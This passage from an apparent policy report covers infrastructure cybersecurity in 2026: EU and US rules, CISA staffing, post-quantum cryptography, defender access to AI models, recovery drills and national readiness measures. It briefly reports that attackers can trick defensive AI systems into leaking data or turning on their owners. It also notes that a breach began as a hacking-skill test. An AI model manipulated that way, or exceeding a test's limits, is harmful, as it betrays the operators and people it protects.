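NIS2 mostly exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff, which often have the weakest defences. It takes effect only through national laws, and in May 2025, seven months after the deadline for passing them, the European Commission formally warned 19 member states that they had not fully done so. The UK bill as introduced covers many IT companies that serve hundreds of customers each, but it omits local councils.

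American electricity companies face much stricter cybersecurity rules than water companies. The Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, but withdrew the requirement after several states and water associations sued.

The Pentagon has also paused one of its stricter checks, an outside security assessment that some defence contractors would have needed from 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reports that Davies suspended the requirement and began a review. Without outside assessments, the Pentagon must rely more on what contractors say about their own security.

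### US government changes in autumn 2026

In early October President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which will consult infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force will examine risks to energy, finance, transport, water and biosecurity, and has 120 days to report. The report is therefore unlikely before February 2027.

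The task force will reportedly consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force has no durable strategy authorised by Congress. She has a point, because the task force can only recommend such a duty, and attaching a lasting penalty to it would require a law. Democrats, who have criticised the administration as too deferential to technology companies, take control of Congress in January.

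The White House also replaced its national cyber director, who advises the president and coordinates policy. Trump supported removing Sean Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Reports disagreed about who was in charge afterward. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, named Kirsten Davies as acting director, while Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) said Clayton was filling in and Davies was the nominee. The White House plans to place the director's office within a new structure under two security councils but gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*.

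CISA's staffing probably matters more to a small utility than these appointments, because its staff issue warnings and give technical help. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that about 1,000 people, nearly a third of the workforce, left in the first months of Trump's second term. On 25 November 2026 the White House said that CISA had waived hiring limits, added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more. If nobody else left, 600 recruits would replace about 60% of those losses.

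The homeland security secretary estimated in June that recruiting about 600 people could take a year, and in September about 250 were still waiting for security clearance. Meanwhile, the administration's budget proposal would cut posts. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a yearlong review of the agency's services. Operators may therefore not know for some time which ones they can count on.

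Companies have begun to organise themselves. In November, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of nearly 50 large companies, added chief executives from six more sectors, including healthcare and food, according to a press release carried by Business News This Week. The group also published guidance on preparing for AI-driven attacks. The alliance could help a bank and a telephone company discover that they depend on the same supplier, but companies do not have to join it or follow its guidance.

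On 2 December three US agencies warned that AI models had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat and gave no timetable or technical requirements, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed a faster move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

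The new encryption may need replacing too, because Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography concerns the mathematics behind two of the recommended standards. Rediff's *US Tech Leaders Urge Swift Shift To Quantum-Safe Encryption* (2026) reports that IBM, which helped develop both, thought they would be difficult to crack with current resources but that improvements could lead to new attacks. Software makers therefore have to build products that let operators change the encryption method later. Changing it is fairly easy in a browser but may be impossible in a 20-year-old pump controller.

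### Early access without enough staff

Several programmes help defenders use the best AI models, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which starts with US operators of essential services. EdexLive reports that the US government's Gold Eagle programme, launched in July 2026, coordinates the search for flaws in infrastructure and widens companies' access to advanced models.

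Small organisations can still miss out. A clinic abroad, for example, may not qualify for any of these programmes.

*The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Franco, 2026) proposes background checks and psychological screening for people who control the most dangerous models, and sometimes approval by two people. These checks would make misuse harder, but they would also exclude more small organisations. For example, a utility with one IT worker could not meet a requirement for two-person approval.

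Access also achieves little if nobody can act on the results. Suppose a free AI tool finds 200 flaws in a town's systems, each takes three hours to fix and test, and the town's only technician can spare six hours a week. The repairs will take 100 weeks. Fixing just the ten flaws that attackers could reach from the internet would take five weeks, but identifying those ten takes skill, so the town may gain more from a visiting expert than from a better model.

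The AI tool needs supervision as well. CSIS warns that attackers can trick a defensive AI system into revealing private information or turning its defences against its owner. It also cites experts who say AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10% of cases. A technician who installs AI-written patches without checking them could therefore make the network less safe.

CSIS says small utilities will probably need a combination of expertise, money and pressure. Its main proposals are:

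- Technology companies would form a coalition, ideally with government encouragement, to help secure old industrial systems and would release some of their tools free.
- Developers would publish patches for common products openly, while specialists would write custom ones for unusual equipment.
- Congress would require, or at least reward, finding and fixing flaws.
- The federal government would set a security baseline for all software it buys, starting six months after agreeing the criteria.
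- A new research centre would collect reports of breaches and publish trends every quarter.

The purchasing rule looks the most useful for the effort involved. Government is a large customer, and a town that buys the same product would get the safer version without negotiating for it. The rule would not improve equipment the town already owns.

CSIS also suggests that small organisations are safer when they move data to cloud servers, where they share the defences of large companies. Google's philanthropic arm funded the report, and Google sells cloud services. The advice is still reasonable for billing records, but a water company must also be able to run its pumps when the cloud is unavailable.

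### Does resilience need too many capable institutions?

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is poor at the legislation, funding and cooperation that resilience needs, and CISA's loss of staff supports their claim.

This matters more when a defence needs several institutions to succeed together. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 80% chance of doing their job on time. A defence that needs all five to succeed has a 33% chance of working (0.8⁵). If each body instead provides a separate defence, four of the five will work on average. Governments with weak institutions should therefore start with measures that one organisation can complete alone. A water company can fit a separate pressure alarm without waiting for Congress, and a software company can turn on automatic updates for all its customers.

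This answers only part of the objection, because small operators still need outside money and experts, and somebody competent has to send them. Franco points out that the United States usually copes with disasters by moving help from unaffected regions, which would be difficult if AI-enabled attacks hit many regions at once. Regulators also have to be able to notice when an organisation has done the work badly, and testing helps them do that.

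### Drills, authorised attacks and national exercises

The most direct test of readiness is a timed restoration drill, in which staff switch off a system, or a copy of it, and measure how long they take to restore the service from backups. In its guidance, the alliance asks company leaders, "Have we proved, through real testing, that we can recover?" Current rules often require less. US grid operators have to test their recovery plans about once every 15 months, but they can do so through a discussion. Only the most important systems need a practical exercise, which must take place every three years.

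Drills should test every fallback. Franco recommends the US military's practice of planning a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency method for each vital task. To communicate, a water company might use mobile phones, then satellite phones, then radios, then drivers carrying messages. A drill that disables only the mobile phones could miss problems with the later methods, such as flat radio batteries.

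EU rules require the most important financial firms to undergo a realistic penetration test (an authorised attack) at least every three years. The useful results are how long the intruders went unnoticed, how long staff took to remove them and whether they reached a vital system. Some attackers using the ARTEX tool gained privileged access in under three hours, so a team that takes five hours to notice an intruder has failed, even if it later removes the intruder.

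AI agents could make these tests cheap enough for small organisations. The agents also need strict limits, since the Hugging Face breach began as a test of hacking skill. Tests of pumps, drug dispensers or power equipment should run on a copy or a spare, because a mistake on the live system could injure someone.

Repair speed is another useful measure. US federal agencies must now fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days, IBTimes UK reports. An agency should measure the time until it repairs the last affected machine, rather than the average repair time.

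National exercises test whether organisations can work together, for example when hospitals and telephone companies want the same generator fuel. Their value depends on whether anyone fixes the problems they reveal. In 2016 the UK rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that its plans could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 recommendations. A minister who orders an exercise should therefore set a date for repeating the parts that failed.

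### Measuring a whole country

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing how well a country could withstand AI-related harm by using three groups of measurable indicators. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover soon after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that reduce the risk.

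Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. One indicator of coping capacity is whether hospitals train for a chemical or biological attack. In a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two had done so in the previous 12 months. Six hospitals are far too few to judge a country. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 4% to 78%. Gandhi and colleagues call the finding anecdotal, and they had no agreed standard for what share would be enough.

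Australia also shows how far a country's formal arrangements can differ from its practice. An international cybersecurity index placed it in the top tier in 2024, but only 15% of its government entities met the required cybersecurity practices that year. The index mostly measures national commitments such as laws, agencies and strategies, so the compliance rate is more useful to an official deciding where to send help.

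Gandhi and colleagues sensibly did not calculate an overall score for Australia, because a single number could let excellent laws mask untested backups. They suggest that AI developers could use such assessments when setting safeguards, but if an index overstated a country's readiness, a developer relying on it might release a model there that the country was not ready for.

### A good plan that fails a drill

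Suppose a regulator checks whether each hospital has a written recovery plan, offline backups, a contact list and a target for restoring its records within 24 hours. One hospital has all four and gets full marks. It then holds its first drill, with these invented results:

| Step | Time in the plan | Time in the drill | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the people who can restore the system | 1 hour | 5 hours | Two people on the contact list had left |
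| Open the backup | 2 hours | 14 hours | The password was stored on the system that was down |
| Copy 54 terabytes of records back | 12 hours | 60 hours | The connection ran at a fifth of the expected speed |
| Check the records and reconnect the wards | 9 hours | 17 hours | Nobody had agreed which wards came first |
| **Total** | **24 hours** | **96 hours** | |

The hospital took four days to recover instead of one, although it had every document the regulator asked for. Staff can fix three of the four problems in an afternoon by updating the contact list, keeping the password in a safe and agreeing the order of the wards. Even if those three steps then take as long as planned, recovery will still take 72 hours because the connection is slow, so the hospital has to buy a faster one or prepare its wards to work on paper for three days.

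A regulator could ask how many hours a hospital's last drill took, rather than whether the hospital has a plan. Hospitals might then choose easy drills, so the regulator would need to set the scenario and occasionally arrive unannounced. Publishing each hospital's result would show criminals which ones were desperate enough to pay a ransom, so the regulator could publish regional totals instead and use the individual results to decide which hospitals get a technician first.
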